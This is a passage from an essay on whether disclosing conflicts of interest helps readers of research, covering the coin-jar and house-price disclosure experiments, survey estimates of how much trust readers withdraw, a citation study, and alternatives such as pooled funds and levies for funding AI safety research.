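American funders also have to keep their conditions close to the work they pay for. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive federal money for fighting AIDS, because the rule reached beyond the funded programme. Asking who else is paying for a project is legally much safer than demanding a university's full donor list. Making AI companies report all their payments, as drug companies must, would require a law.

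### Does disclosure help?

People who disclose a conflict may behave worse afterwards. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005; details also in Cain's dissertation of the same title). Of the 147 student participants, 67 acted as advisers and 80 as estimators. Advisers examined each of six jars closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value.

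Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses, and in one group the advisers did too. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of those two groups, a note under the suggestion disclosed this incentive.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
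| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but estimators discounted them by only about $2.50 more, a change that could be due to chance. The estimators' errors grew and their earnings fell, though the fall in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt they had given fair warning, which the researchers call *moral licensing*. They may also have been offsetting the discount they expected.

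The jars were an awkward choice because the students tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice sometimes brought estimates closer to the true value. Cain's next experiment used four houses in Pittsburgh and 261 people, who stayed in the same pairs throughout. Conflicted advisers had to write out any disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it, so the effect of disclosure on advice did not depend on the jars.

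Later experiments were more encouraging. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews studies in which disclosure reduced bias if advisers could build a reputation, if clients could punish them, or if professional norms told them to put clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. In one, advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, and feedback often revealed that their advice had fallen outside it. A biased doctor or scientist usually believes the advice, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars, with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure could make the problem worse, and might be unnecessary if advisers had to compete for clients.

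A research paper differs from the advice in the jar experiments because readers can examine its methods and compare its results with other papers, and its author doesn't usually earn more for each reader who believes it. The experiments are a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but they don't show that naming a study's funders makes the study worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, also found that it helped to show people biased and unbiased advice side by side. Someone reviewing the evidence on a model's safety could present company-funded and independent studies the same way.

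### How readers react

Surveys suggest that readers discount conflicted research heavily. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, revealing a conflict reduced trust by 28% on average. They argue that this understates the discount, because readers already suspect that some papers have conflicts. Suppose readers would give 100 points to a paper they knew had no conflict and 61 to one they knew had a conflict. If 39% of papers have conflicts and readers can't tell which, they will give every paper about 85. Learning of a conflict then lowers a paper's score by 28%, from 85 to 61, but 61 is 39% below the score of a paper known to have no conflict.

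If trust falls by a fraction *r* and readers expect a fraction *λ* of papers to have conflicts, the full discount is *r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*)). The 39% for *λ* comes from a count of potential conflicts in a leading economics journal. ProMarket published a critique that questioned this figure and other assumptions behind the measure. The discount would be 28% if readers expected no conflicts and 49% if they expected conflicts in 60% of papers. The researchers also had to turn words into numbers, for example by counting "somewhat" less trust as a fall of 20%.

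The calculation is a good argument for disclosure, whatever the exact figures. Readers can't distinguish a paper without a conflict of interest from the others, so they give it 85 points instead of 100. A disclosure rule that readers trusted would restore those 15 points.

Readers seem to react less in practice than in surveys. In *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023) studied over 17,000 articles in seven medical journals. Articles with disclosed conflicts had more than two and a half times as many citations as the others, probably because companies work with leading researchers. To separate this from the effect of disclosure, Leuz and colleagues tracked citations to an author's older article after the author first disclosed a conflict in a newer one. Those citations fell by up to 7% relative to citations to articles by similar authors who disclosed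 nothing. Leuz and colleagues also mention a study in emergency medicine in which disclosures had no effect on referees.

Disclosure may do little for someone reading a single paper. It is more useful to people who sort many papers, such as a reviewer comparing industry-funded and independent results, or a public funder that doesn't want to reward laboratories for work a company paid for.

### Alternatives to disclosure

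Recusal keeps people with a conflict of interest out of decisions such as reviewing a paper or awarding a grant. Medicine tried this and ran short of experts. According to Leuz and colleagues, *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet* refused to publish certain articles by authors with relevant financial ties, but later relaxed their bans because they struggled to find qualified authors without such ties. The US drug regulator loosened a similar ban on its advisers. AI safety is a smaller field than medicine, so the shortage would probably be worse.

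However, a funder needs only a few reviewers for each decision and can take some of them from neighbouring fields. Outsiders may even be stricter. When Barrios and colleagues described a trading-strategy paper whose author had received $1m in consulting fees, trust fell by 36% among economists who study competition between companies but by only 15% among financial economists. Eben told Shi that her experience was the opposite, because she knows more about who funds whom in her own field.

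Companies could instead pay into a blind pooled fund. An independent board would award the grants, and researchers wouldn't know which company's money they had received. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has run a similar system since 1980, though not a blind one. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each supply about half of its core budget, and separate committees choose the studies and review the results.

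It would be hard to keep AI researchers from knowing who funded them, because so few companies could pay and a researcher testing Claude would know which company might dislike the results. That knowledge would matter less if companies had to commit their money for several years and couldn't withdraw it after a bad result. The fund could still publish each company's total contribution so that readers knew who had paid for it. The AI Safety Fund could become something like this if the Frontier Model Forum published those amounts and let an independent board award the grants.

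The legal scholar Ioannis Lianos has suggested that companies that fund research should also pay for research supporting the opposing view. Monti called the idea laudable but a bit difficult to administer. In AI, it would sometimes be hard to identify the opposing view, as with METR's finding about the pace of Anthropic's progress.

A levy would make the companies' payments compulsory. Britain introduced one for gambling companies in April 2025 to replace their voluntary donations, and a fifth of the money is for research, mainly through UKRI. A levy of 0.1% on the $62.4bn that American companies spent on their own AI research and development in 2023 would have raised about $62m, more than the Alignment Project's total funding. The main objection is that the body spending the levy would have an interest in the industry's growth, but no single study would noticeably change its income, and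 no company could stop paying because it disliked a study. The larger obstacle is that a legislature would have to pass the levy over the companies' opposition.

Larger public budgets would avoid that dependence, and Eben and Monti both preferred them to more elaborate schemes for private money. But public funding is far smaller than industry spending. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that US federal grants for misinformation research came to $267m over four years, while Meta spent $43.8bn on research and development in 2024 alone, although most of that had nothing to do with its effects on users.

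Governments can bias research too. Barrios and colleagues cite evidence that government-funded studies find 33% larger economic benefits from public spending than unfunded ones. They also cite a comparison of papers on central banks' bond-buying programmes, in which every paper with a central bank author found a significant effect on output, but only half of the others did. Relying on a mix of funders with different interests is therefore safer than relying on governments alone. Researchers would still need companies' data. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society.
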